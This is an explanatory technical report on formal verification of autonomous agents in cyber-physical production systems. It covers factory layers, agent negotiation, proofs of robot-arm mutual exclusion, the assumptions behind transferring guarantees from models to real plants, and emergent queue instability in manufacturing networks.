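# Cyber-physical production systems and the assumptions behind formal verification of interacting autonomous agents

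## Production systems made of autonomous agents, and what formal verification does

A cyber-physical production system is a manufacturing system in which networked computers sense, decide and act on physical machines and materials. *Cyber-physical production systems* (Monostori, 2014) gives the most cited definition, according to Wu, Goepp and Siadat in *Cyber Physical Production Systems*. It describes autonomous and cooperative elements that connect with one another as the situation requires, at every level from a single process up to the logistics network. The machines can therefore make some decisions themselves, and which machines work together can change from hour to hour.

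Formal verification proves that a design has some property, for instance that two robots never collide, by reasoning about a mathematical model of the system. The more freely the machines in a production system make decisions and connect to each other, the harder it is to write a model that the real factory will continue to match.

### The layers of a factory

Most factories arrange their computers in layers, usually described using the ISA-95 standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Level 0 is the physical process itself. Level 1 holds the sensors and the actuators (motors, valves and other devices that move something). Level 2 holds the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that repeatedly read the sensors, run a short program and set the actuators. Level 3 is coordination software, which assigns orders to machines, and Level 4 is business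 planning.

Level 2 responds within fractions of a second, while Level 3 works in shifts, hours and days, according to the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*. Traditionally, commands travel down this pyramid and reports travel up. Monostori expects cyber-physical production systems to keep part of this structure. PLCs would stay close to the process, because critical control loops need their speed, while the levels above would become more decentralised. This affects verification because a PLC program is often short and fixed, which makes it well suited to formal proof, while most of the new autonomy is in the software above it.

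### From a fixed line to negotiating agents

On a fixed production line, every product visits the same stations in the same order, and a central controller holds the schedule. Reconfiguring such a line means significant downtime, as Bartels, Komesker and colleagues from Volkswagen and German research institutes point out in *Dependable Cyber-Physical Matrix Production Systems utilizing Holonic Multi-Agent Systems*. They work instead on matrix production, in which driverless vehicles carry parts between modular stations and the route can differ from one part to the next.

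Agents often control such a hall. An agent is a software or robotic unit that pursues its own goal by choosing actions based on what it observes. *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration* (Lim and Kovalenko, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which each physical part has a product agent and each machine or robot has a resource agent. The product agent holds a process plan, which is an ordered list of the properties the part must acquire, and a history of what other agents have done to the part. The resource agent holds a small model of its machine, consisting of the states a part can reach there, the events the machine can start, and a function that gives the new state for each pair of state and event. The product agent looks for a machine whose model contains a path to the next property on its list and sends a request,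 which the resource agent evaluates. The hall's schedule emerges from many such exchanges.

*Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* describes a system that Bussmann and Schild designed at DaimlerChrysler, in which workpieces auction off their next task and machines bid for it. When choosing among the bids, a workpiece takes into account how much work each machine already has and whether the machine's outgoing stream is blocked. According to *Smart Agents in Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems*, by Leitão, Karnouskos and colleagues, the system was installed in 2001 in a plant making engine cylinder heads and ran for five years, with a reported 20% gain in productivity. The same paper traces industrial agents back to a steel rod mill in Melbourne in the mid-1990s.

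Distributing control involves a trade-off. Bartels and colleagues credit central control with the best overall plans, but it scales badly and one failure can stop everything. Agents that act on local information respond faster and scale better, but they risk unstable behaviour and worse results for the hall as a whole. Bartels and colleagues choose a hybrid design, with coordinating agents above the local ones.

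### What learning adds

The DaimlerChrysler agents followed rules that engineers had written. Newer systems also contain learning-enabled components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data rather than write as rules. An example is a neural network that assesses weld quality from a photograph. Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini (2024), in *Model-based Trustworthiness Evaluation of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, say that machine learning is used in production to build and update predictive models, trace faults to their causes, and tune process parameters. The results either support a human decision or control the machines directly.

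In a documented case of the direct kind from 2025, several agents built by the automation company Yokogawa control the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a score. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the company built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and assessed their reliability. It then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would stay in force. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity.

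These appear to be the companies' own figures. A gas plant is also more predictable than an assembly hall, because the material flows through fixed pipes. But Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that Yokogawa's definition of this kind of control includes handling, to a certain extent, situations the AI has not met before. An engineer who wants a proof has to determine what the agents will do in those situations, which is not possible from the training record alone.

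In a more recent example from assembly, the Chinese robot maker UBTECH began production at a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. By the company's own account in Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, humanoid robots there load and move the components for more robots. Central software schedules orders, distributes material and monitors quality. It is unclear from that account how much of this depends on learned behaviour.

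Lim and Kovalenko go further, though so far only in simulation. When a machine fails, a large language model (a neural network trained on text) picks another machine to take over and proposes new settings for it, such as a longer reach for a robot. An ordinary program then checks the proposal against fixed minimum and maximum limits and returns it to the model with feedback if it falls outside them. As in Fadhili, conventional safeguards remain around the learned component, and these are far easier to analyse than the component itself.

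### Why these plants are hard to describe

A factory is hard to model even without learning. Walter (2023), in *VALI-CPPS*, a presentation from the German research institute OFFIS, gives several reasons. Electromagnetism, heat, pressure and mechanics all act in the same plant, so describing it takes many disciplines. Most production lines are one of a kind, so nobody can spread the cost of a careful model over many copies. Systems run for decades, and some parts may be more than a century old. Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini, in *Trustworthiness-Related Risks in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, add that plants constantly integrate new components, any of which can leave the system with mismatched configurations if engineers don't set it up properly.

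### What formal verification takes in and gives back

Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a model of a system has a stated property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) identifies three inputs to the procedure. The first is the system model, a mathematical description of the machines and their control. The second is the environment model, a description of everything outside the system that can affect it, including people and other agents. The third is the property, stated precisely enough for a computer to check.

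The output is yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that ends in the violation. Some tools also produce a proof for a "yes" that other software can check.

Engineers seldom know exactly what the environment will do, so they usually model it as able to do anything within stated limits, including things that could never happen. If the property holds in this model, it also holds in the real environment, provided the real environment stays within those limits. Seshia and colleagues note that integrated circuit designers routinely use such methods. They also apply the term "formal verification" to simulation guided by a formal specification. A claim that something never happens requires the narrower sense of the term, in which the result covers every behaviour of the model.

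The two basic kinds of property are safety and liveness. A safety property holds if something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, so a recording up to that moment is enough to prove it. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. No finite recording can refute it, because the good event might still come, so a counterexample has to be an endless run. In a model with finitely many states, such a run must contain a loop. The distinction matters in practice because a system can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing, as a factory does when its power is off.

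### Two arms and one station

Suppose two robot arms, A and B, share one assembly station and must never occupy it together. Write *a* for "arm A is in the station" and *b* for "arm B is in the station". The property is then

*G not(a and b)*

where *G*, short for "globally", means "at every moment of every run". It is a safety property.

In the system model, each arm has three states: outside the station (O), holding clearance to enter (C) and inside (I). An arm with clearance enters the station and leaves when it has finished. The arms move one at a time, in any order. In the environment model, parts can arrive for either arm at any moment, and only the two arms can enter the station. That last condition is an assumption about the real factory, and it fails if a technician reaches into the station.

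The two designs differ in how an arm gets clearance. In the first, "look, then enter", an arm gives itself clearance whenever its sensor shows the station empty. In the second, "reserve, then enter", a PLC holds a single reservation and handles one request at a time. An arm gets clearance only by taking that reservation, and it returns the reservation when it leaves. A joint state combines the states of both arms and is written as two letters, with A's first, so CO means A has clearance and B is outside.

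| Joint state | Next states under "look, then enter" | Next states under "reserve, then enter" |
|---|---|---|
| OO (start) | CO, OC | CO, OC |
| CO | IO, CC | IO |
| OC | OI, CC | OI |
| IO | OO | OO |
| OI | OO | OO |
| CC | IC, CI | never reached |
| IC | OC, II | never reached |
| CI | CO, II | never reached |
| II | property violated | never reached |

The first design fails through the sequence in the middle column: OO, CO, CC, IC, II. Arm A checks the station and finds it empty, and arm B does the same before A has moved. A then enters, and B follows because of a reading that is now out of date. Both arms end up in the station even though each obeyed its rule throughout. The second design has only five reachable joint states, and none of them is II, so *G not(a and b)* holds for the model.

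The second design still has a different kind of flaw, because it violates the liveness property that B enters the station again and again. In the loop OO, CO, IO, OO, A takes the reservation every time and B waits forever. Making the arms take strict turns removes this loop, but the property then holds only if A always has another part to fit. If A runs out of parts, it never takes its next turn, and B waits forever.

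### Ways of proving it, and the alternatives

Model checking fills in a table like this automatically. The program starts from the initial state, adds every state that can follow, and continues until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. It needs little human help once the model exists, and it produces counterexamples like the one above. But the number of joint states multiplies with each added machine, so a third arm would raise it from 9 to 27.

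Theorem proving replaces the list with an argument. For the second design, the central claim is that at most one arm has clearance or is inside. This is true at the start, when both arms are outside. Only taking the reservation could increase the number of such arms, and the PLC allows that only when the number is zero, so the claim stays true and two arms can never be inside together. Software checks each step of such a proof. A person often has to find the central claim, but the result can be far more general, and this argument works equally well for two hundred arms.

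Reachability analysis suits quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed. It computes a region containing every position an arm could have reached by a given time, then checks whether that region overlaps a forbidden one. Suppose a sensor locates the tip of an arm to within 2 centimetres and the tip moves at no more than half a metre per second. After 0.2 seconds the tip must be within 12 centimetres of the reading, so it cannot have touched another arm that is further away. The computed region is usually larger than the true one, so an overlap may be a false alarm, but a lack of overlap proves that the arm has not entered the forbidden region.

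Testing runs the real system on chosen cases, and simulation does the same with a model, like the simulator in which Yokogawa trained its agents. Both cover one run at a time, so they can easily miss a fault like the one in the first design. Suppose each arm enters 50 milliseconds after looking, a work cycle lasts 20 seconds, and B looks at a random moment in A's cycle. The arms collide only if they look within 50 milliseconds of each other, which happens in about one cycle in 200. A test of 100 cycles would then have roughly a 60% chance of passing. Testing still has an advantage over any proof about a model, because it uses the actual arms, including whatever the model left out.

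In practice, engineers mix the methods according to the size of the system. Walter proposes model checking for small systems and simulation for large ones. Little has been published on autonomous factories so far. In their 2024 review, Zahid and colleagues narrowed 959 search results to 44 studies that used models to evaluate how trustworthy such systems are. The earliest dates from 2016, and 39 of the 44 demonstrated their technique on a case study. The techniques include fault trees and simulations as well as proofs.

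## From a proof about a model to a claim about a factory

The proof that two robot arms never meet in their shared station covered five joint states in a table, and included no motors, wiring or people. To turn it into a claim about a real assembly cell, an engineer has to add statements about how the cell corresponds to the table. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) formalizes these statements and surveys which ones researchers make.

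### The transfer rule

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, which engineers can establish by theorem proving or reachability analysis without tying it to any particular machine. An operational guarantee is a falsifiable statement about a real system in its real surroundings. An assumption is a condition under which the abstract guarantee carries over to the operational one. The rule that links them is

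(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

where ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letter *G* is the name of a guarantee here, not the operator "globally". The symbols apply as follows to the "reserve, then enter" design.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-arm cell |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | the model | the five-state model, including its environment model |
| *x* | offline artefacts, such as data, logs and trained components from the design stage | the calibration log of the switch that registers when an arm has left |
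| *Ĝ* | the abstract guarantee | no run of the model puts both arms in the station |
| *w* | the real system | the two arms, the PLC and the wiring |
| *e* | the conditions during operation | arriving parts, light, network delay, people nearby |
| *u* | the whole configuration (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*) | all of the above |
| *A* | the assumption | only the two arms enter, and only with the reservation |
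| *G* | the operational guarantee | the two physical arms are never in the station together |

If the model and the artefacts behind it have the property, and the assumption holds for the whole configuration, then the real arms in the hall have the property too.

The assumption applies to all four ingredients because many conditions relate something from the design stage to something on the factory floor. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", which means that the data a system observes in operation follow the same statistical pattern as the data engineers used to train and calibrate it. Engineers cannot check this condition from the training and calibration data alone.

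The rule is close to a definition. Anyone could satisfy it by choosing as *A* the guarantee itself, that the arms never share the station, and would learn nothing. An assumption is useful if somebody can check it more easily than the guarantee. A technician can confirm in a few minutes that the PLC stores only one reservation, but nobody can watch every future run of the cell.

The demand for falsifiability also limits which properties can carry over from the model to the factory. A liveness property such as "B enters the station again and again" cannot serve as an operational guarantee, because no recording can refute it. Engineers would have to promise something like "B enters at least once every ten minutes". That property is stronger, and proving it requires timing information that the five-state model leaves out.

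### When an assumption fails

A requirement is something engineers commit to making true, while an assumption is something they rely on being true. This distinction is central to the framework that Zave and Michael Jackson describe in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), in which a specification of the machine and facts about its surroundings must together imply the requirement. The same statement can be a requirement for one person and an assumption for another. For example, "An arm leaves the station within ten seconds" is a requirement for the arm's supplier and an assumption for whoever proves that the other arm will get its turn. Problems are likely when everyone assumes something that is nobody's requirement, because nobody is then responsible for keeping it true.

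If an assumption is false, the proof no longer supports the guarantee, but the guarantee may still hold. When a technician reaches into the station, the assumption that only the arms enter is false, yet the two arms have still not met. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, calls this loss of support an undercutting defeater. Engineers then need new evidence for the guarantee. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a video of both arms in the station, and it means the engineers need a new design.

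A stronger assumption makes the proof easier and the result narrower. "Nobody is in the hall" is stronger than "nobody reaches into the station", but a proof that relies on it does not apply during the day shift, when people are in the hall. At the extreme, an assumption excludes everything. Suppose a modeller states that an arm in the station never stops, and also that it stands still there for eight seconds. No run in which an arm enters can satisfy both, so every claim about what happens inside the station is proved. Li and colleagues require an assumption to be satisfiable, which excludes such cases, and falsifiable, which excludes empty assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably". *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) warns more generally that assumptions make verification tractable, but modelling errors can leave engineers with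 less assurance than they suppose.

Li and colleagues are not quite consistent. Their introduction defines an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but their rule uses it as a sufficient one. If "only the arms enter" were necessary for the operational guarantee, a technician's hand in the station would mean that the arms had met, which is absurd. The definition makes more sense as a statement about the proof. This proof depends on all its assumptions, which together are sufficient, but a different proof might do without some of them.

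### Twelve kinds of assumption at one station

Li and colleagues sort the assumptions they found into 14 types. A similar sorting for the "reserve, then enter" cell gives the 12 kinds below. Their scheme has no separate type for two of these, the assumptions that the formal property matches what people wanted and that the proof software works.

| Kind | What has to be true of the cell | How it could fail |
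|---|---|---|
| Specification | Keeping the arms from sharing the station is what the engineers wanted | The arms collide just outside the border that the engineers drew around the station |
| Abstraction | Three states per arm leave out nothing that matters | Arm A has left, but the long part in its gripper still reaches into the station |
| Model validity | The arms move only as the model allows | After a software update, an arm's route to its rest position crosses the station |
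| Starting states | Both arms are outside and the reservation is free when the program starts | After a power cut, the PLC restarts with a free reservation while A is still inside |
| Timing | The PLC finishes one request before it handles the next | Two tasks on the PLC both read "free" before either writes "taken" |
| Sensing | The switch that registers an arm's departure gives a correct signal | A metal chip jams the switch, and the PLC frees the reservation too early |
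| Perception | If a camera replaces the switch, its neural network recognises an arm in any light | Low sun through a new window makes an arm look like background |
| Actuation | An arm without clearance stays where it is | A worn brake lets the arm drift across the border |
| Other agents | No other machine enters the station | A route-planning agent sends a driverless vehicle through it |
| People | Nobody moves an arm by hand while the program runs | A technician steers A manually to free a stuck part, without taking the reservation |
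| Faults and attacks | Messages to the PLC really come from the arms | An intruder on the network sends "A has left" |
| Proof tools | The model checker explores every reachable state | A bug makes it skip a transition and report "yes" |

Mistakes in the specification are hard to catch because a proof takes the specification as given. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell much like this one, in which two robot arms share an assembly station and must obey one ordering rule and one mutual-exclusion rule. A large language model drafts the task plan. A program then searches the plan's reachable states for violations and returns any it finds to the language model for repair. Over twenty trials, the resulting plans satisfied 92.5% of the rules, compared with 50% when the language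 model worked only from the rules in plain English.

Such a score means little if the formal rules differ from the intended ones. Lim and colleagues use a language model to help translate the English rules into logic, and they assume that a domain expert has validated the result. The expert may have to catch a small error. Suppose *a* in the formula *G not(a and b)* came to mean "arm A enters" instead of "arm A is in the station", and likewise for *b*. The formula would then hold in a run where B enters a second after A, while A is still in the station.

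Lim and colleagues also state the assumptions that the system can observe the events relevant to safety and that the available machines can make the product. A claim about the physical cell further requires that the arms carry out the planned moves and start from the positions used in the plan, but Lim and colleagues do not list either assumption.

Abstraction leaves things out of a model, and whether the rest is accurate is a question of model validity. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) calls the resulting problem the "reality gap", in which models never come close enough to the real world to ensure that their results transfer.

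Timing and actuation are easy to overlook because a machine can malfunction even when its program is correct. In *Scalable Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems*, de Niz lists three separate things engineers have to prove about a machine such as a brake: the software chooses the correct action, it does so at the right time, and the action has the correct physical effect. The five-state model covers only the choice of action.

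Assumptions about sensing can be quite exact. Li and colleagues highlight a controller whose safety proof holds if at most *k* measurements go missing in any window of *m*. Anyone with the sensor's log can test this condition. It is hard to think of a comparable test for an assumption like "recognises an arm in any light".

### What researchers write down

To find out which assumptions researchers state, Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. In each paper they marked the guarantees, the conditions behind them, and any statement of what happens if a condition fails. They looked for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". They developed their tags from the papers rather than in advance, and double-coded a sample of 10–20% to check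 for consistency.

The result was 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, or about four and three per paper. Since one assumption could carry several tags, there were 637 assumption tags in all:

| Category | Share of assumption tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% |
| External constraints (other agents, people, faults, fixed tools such as simulators) | 19.0% |
| Physical (dynamics, actuation, starting states, timing) | 18.7% |
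| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

System abstraction alone accounts for 35.5% of the tags and model validity for another 14.3%.

The low share for sensing and perception is worrying because safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, and a machine usually has to detect where things are to operate safely. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of feasibility (whether a valid plan exists) or performance. Li and colleagues also found that papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks themselves, and that many safety claims held only when the system started in a declared state.

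These shares measure what people wrote, not what goes wrong in factories. Some authors may have left out conditions for lack of space, and the broad "abstraction" tag may have absorbed assumptions about sensors. Li and colleagues also excluded research on human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, which all matter in a factory, so the figures don't show how well those fields state their assumptions. The survey was not specific to manufacturing, and Li and colleagues suggest repeating it for industrial automation. Still, four stated assumptions per paper is far fewer than the twelve kinds that one simple station needs. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) similarly reports that software developers rarely document their environment assumptions in full.

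### How the doubts add up

A proof needs all of its assumptions at once, so *A* is really a conjunction: *A*₁ and *A*₂ and so on. Suppose there are twenty, and each is 99% likely to hold. The chance that at least one fails is greatest if no two ever fail together, and in that case it is the sum of the individual chances, 20 × 1% = 20%. So however the assumptions are related,

P(all twenty hold) ≥ 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80

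If the twenty assumptions are independent, their probabilities multiply, giving 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If they always fail together, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99. In their work on probability and deductive logic, Adams and Levine state the principle behind the lower bound: the uncertainty of a soundly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Bloomfield and Rushby apply both the sum and the product to safety arguments.

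The arms may well stay apart even if an assumption fails, so the probability that they avoid a collision is at least 80%. Raising this lower bound to 99% would require each of the twenty assumptions to be 99.95% likely to hold.

Any such figure must also be tied to a period of time. If each assumption has a 99% chance of holding for one month, and both months and assumptions are independent, the chance that all twenty hold for a whole year is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%. Real failures are not independent, since a worn brake stays worn and one new lamp can disrupt several cameras. Because failures can coincide in this way, all the assumptions are more likely to hold in any given month than they would be if failures were independent, but backup sensors are less useful.

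The bigger difficulty is that nobody has measured most of these probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on them, citing a study by Graydon and Holloway which found that all 12 of the proposals it examined for quantifying confidence in safety arguments could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that rough grades may do instead, for instance with a rule that 15 to 25 claims of "high" confidence combine to "medium". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies their framework to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and suggests that it will allow useful comparisons even if it cannot give an absolute probability.

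Comparing the doubts about each assumption is enough to decide which one to work on first. If one assumption carries a 10% doubt and the others 1% each, halving the large doubt improves the bound more than removing four of the small ones.

### The central argument and its weak points

For production systems whose agents learn and affect one another, these points combine into an argument:

1. A proof covers a model.
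2. Its result carries over to a factory only under assumptions.
3. For interacting, learning agents, those assumptions include claims about what the agents and their surroundings will do in the future.
4. Engineers can test or monitor such claims, but cannot prove them from the model.
5. So confidence in the factory depends on confidence in those claims.

Premise 1 seems largely wrong for software, because verification tools can analyse the very program that runs on a PLC rather than a separate model of it. The remaining doubts concern the compiler, the processor and the meaning that the tool assigns to each instruction. Premise 1 still holds for the arm, however. Reading code can settle only one of de Niz's three questions, the choice of action. Whether the arm stops in time depends on its brake, which the proof represents as a few equations.

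We can rely less on premise 2 if we build the model from measurements of the real machine. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) does this for robots. The method records a robot's outputs in a series of test cases. For each case, it computes the region of outputs that the model allows, given the same inputs and starting state, and it chooses the model so that every recorded output lies inside its region. Such a model is called reachset conformant. If the computed region stays clear of a forbidden zone, then so did the robot in that test. Conformance covers only the recorded tests and their duration, so any claim about future runs still assumes that the tests were representative. The procedure also looks for the smallest regions that contain the data, which avoids needless false alarms but leaves little room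 for movements that never came up in the tests.

Premise 3 is the most vulnerable, but engineers can sometimes make the agents' conduct irrelevant. If the PLC controls a physical lock that keeps an arm out of the station unless it holds the reservation, the proof of mutual exclusion works for any two arms, regardless of what they have learned or how they choose their moves. The proof still relies on the lock and the switch, but not on predictions about a neural network. This is a good reason to keep safety functions in small, fixed mechanisms outside the learned components.

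The same approach does not work for liveness. If A may do anything, it may take the reservation and never return it, so proving that B gets its turn requires some assumption about how A behaves. The PLC cannot cancel an overdue reservation, because A may still be inside. Planning for the worst case also reduces output, and *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* notes the trade-off between a safe system and one too restrictive to use. Premise 3 therefore seems true of throughput and fair access, but only sometimes of collisions.

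The usual reply to premise 4 is to enlarge the model. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify each component under assumptions about the others and then chain the results together. A proof about arm A's controller might show that A always returns the reservation, and the proof about B's turn could then rely on that result. Engineers can also make some assumptions true by design. A network that sends messages at fixed times puts a firm limit on delay, and a fence keeps people out. Software can also help find assumptions. In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, a model checker tests whether a proposed condition on a component's inputs is enough to guarantee the property.

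All of this moves assumptions to places where they are easier to check, which helps a lot, but some always remain. The proof about A's controller relies on assumptions about A's motors, and somebody can leave the fence open. The model checker confirms that a condition would be enough, without checking whether the factory meets it. Combining different kinds of evidence into a defensible claim about a whole system is also difficult in practice, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists explaining how to do so as a research objective.

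If a cell has run for five years without a collision, its owner has good reason for confidence even without a proof. Step 5 therefore goes too far if it means that confidence in a factory can come only from proofs and their assumptions. The confidence that a proof adds does depend on its assumptions.

This dependence can also be a matter of degree, and Peper and colleagues have a method for measuring it. Suppose a camera detects whether the station is empty. From recorded runs, engineers build a model in which each error rate is a range, such as a 0.1% to 0.4% chance that the camera reports an occupied station as empty. A model checker finds the worst case over all rates within these ranges, which gives an upper bound *β* on the chance that a run violates the property.

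Now the company moves the cell to a hall with different lighting. The engineers record new runs there and calculate the probability, 1 − *γ*, that the new error rates still lie within the old ranges. They can then say with confidence 1 − *γ* that a run satisfies the property with a probability of at least 1 − *β*. If *γ* is 10% and *β* is 2%, they can be 90% confident that at least 98% of runs will be safe. The more the new lighting changes the error rates, the larger *γ* becomes and the weaker the guarantee.

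Peper and colleagues tested the method only on a synthetic waypoint-following task and a simulated car that has to gain momentum between two hills, so its value on a production line is unproven. It requires engineers to know the controller and the physics exactly, and to collect runs in the new surroundings before relying on the guarantee. The second requirement is hard to meet in a factory where many agents keep learning, because their behaviour may have changed by the time engineers have analysed the runs.

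## How machines that each act sensibly can overload a line together

Two machines can each have enough capacity for the average amount of work they receive, operate exactly as designed, and still build up queues that grow forever. Assume-guarantee reasoning that only compares each machine's capacity with its average workload therefore can't rule out overload.

This is a case of emergent behaviour, meaning a property of the whole system that checking each component separately does not reveal. The growing queues are emergent even if an engineer expects them, because examining one machine at a time will never show them. A worn brake may surprise everyone in the hall, but the failure isn't emergent, because a check of that arm would have found it. The "look, then enter" design was another example of emergent behaviour, since both arms obeyed their rule and still met in the station. Emergent behaviour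 can also be predictable, and in the case below a few lines of algebra are enough to predict it.

### Two machines at 70% load

*Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems* (Kumar and Seidman, 1990) showed that a line with enough capacity can still need unlimited space for waiting parts. The following example is based on that paper and on a closely related network that Rybko and Stolyar introduced in 1992. One part of each type arrives every hour.

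| | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | machine A, 0.1 hours | machine B, 0.6 hours |
| Type 2 | machine B, 0.1 hours | machine A, 0.6 hours |

Each machine receives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 hours of work per hour, a load of 70%. Each gives priority to last steps and is never idle while it has work waiting. The priority rule looks sensible because a last step completes a part, which can then leave the hall. An agent rewarded for each finished part might well learn this rule.

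The fluid approximation makes the line easy to analyse. It treats parts as a continuous liquid that flows at average rates, which is accurate when queues are long. Suppose *x* type 1 parts are waiting at A and the rest of the line is empty. A performs first steps at 10 parts per hour and passes the parts to B, which can complete only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, per hour. B therefore stays busy with type 1 parts until it has completed the original *x* and all those that arrived in the meantime. If this takes *T* hours, then

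*T*/0.6 = *x* + *T*, so *T* = 0.6*x*/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5*x*

B performs no first steps during these 1.5*x* hours, so 1.5*x* type 2 parts queue up at B. The roles then swap. B quickly passes these parts to A, which is busy with their last steps for 1.5 times as many hours as there were parts. Meanwhile, type 1 parts queue up at A.

| Hours since the start | Parts waiting | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of type 1 | A |
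| 150 | 150 of type 2 | B |
| 375 | 225 of type 1 | A |
| 712.5 | about 338 of type 2 | B |

Two parts arrive every hour and only 1.67 leave, so the number of parts on the line grows by a third of a part per hour, or eight parts a day. Yet the machines look underused. In the first 150 hours, A spends 25 hours on 250 first steps and is idle for the other 125 hours.

### Why growth needs last steps longer than half an hour

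If the last step takes *m* hours instead of 0.6, the same calculation gives *T* = *mx*/(1 − *m*). Each swap therefore multiplies the queue by *m*/(1 − *m*), which exceeds 1 only if *m* exceeds one half. The length of the first step does not affect this factor, provided it is shorter than the last step.

This threshold exists because the two machines almost never perform last steps at the same time. While B is working on last steps, it sends no type 2 parts to A, so A soon has no last steps to do. The same holds with the machines reversed. The priority rules have accidentally created the kind of mutual exclusion that engineers wanted for the two robot arms. Together, last steps therefore get only about one hour of machine time per hour, but they need 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 hours.

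*Spontaneous Resonances and the Coherent States of the Queuing Networks* (2007) likewise reports that in the fluid version of the Rybko-Stolyar network, which has the same routes and priorities, each machine is empty for a positive fraction of the time while the total amount of fluid grows linearly. It also recounts Rybko and Stolyar's result that the real network, with its random arrivals, settles into an equilibrium if and only if the fluid always drains away eventually. The network is still used as a test case, for example in *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints* (2026), with each machine at 95% load.

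The queues also grow when parts are whole units and the line starts empty. Suppose type 1 parts arrive on the hour and type 2 parts at half past, and machines do a last step before a first step when both become ready at the same moment. The queues at successive swaps are then 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 parts, all within 23 hours. If both types arrive on the hour, the two machines do their first steps together and then their last steps together, and the line is empty again after 0.7 hours. It can run like this forever, so an engineer who tested the line only with simultaneous arrivals would see nothing wrong. Kumar and Seidman similarly found exact starting conditions under which a line is stable, but the stability is fragile.

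### Why the local test passes

The load test correctly shows that each machine has enough working hours, but it assumes that work arrives steadily enough for the machine to use them. A cannot save its 125 idle hours for later. The parts for A's last steps come from B, which holds type 2 parts back for 150 hours and then releases them in a burst. A then does the same to B with type 1 parts. Each machine's test assumes that the other machine releases parts steadily, and neither does.

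A stricter limit on the load would not help much, because the load does not show how each machine's time is split between the first and last steps. Suppose the first step took 0.25 hours and the last step 0.45. Each machine would still be at 70% load, but the multiplier would be 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and a queue of 100 would shrink to 82 and then 67. To tell the two lines apart, an engineer has to add the last-step times of both machines.

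Stability also depends on the routes that parts take. Kumar and Seidman trace the instability to the interaction of two feedback loops. Material flows in a cycle between the machines, and each machine chooses its next job according to its queues. A fixed line lacks the first loop, but matrix production brings it back, since one part may go from machine A to machine B and the next from B to A.

The same distinction matters for the computers that run software agents. In *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied networks of servers that run large language models. They proved that a broad class of scheduling rules that never waste available capacity achieves the maximum throughput if requests never travel in a cycle. They also constructed a counterexample with cyclic routes, modelled on the Rybko-Stolyar network, in which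 this guarantee fails.

### First come, first served, and other reasonable rules

Replacing the priority rule with a fairer one does not always prevent overload. *"First come, first served" can be unstable* (Seidman, 1994) gives examples of lines with adequate capacity in which unfinished parts accumulate without limit, even though every machine serves parts in order of arrival. As in the two-machine line, the same pattern repeats on a larger scale each time.

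Seidman's examples have no randomness, but Bramson (1994) proved in *Instability of FIFO Queueing Networks* that networks with random arrivals and service times can also be unstable, even with just two queues. In his networks, parts return to the same queue several times, and one queue has a single slow step and many quick ones. In a companion paper, *Instability of FIFO Queueing Networks with Quick Service Times*, he constructed unstable networks in which the load at every queue is as small as desired, so keeping loads below some fixed level does not guarantee that every "first come, first served" line is stable.

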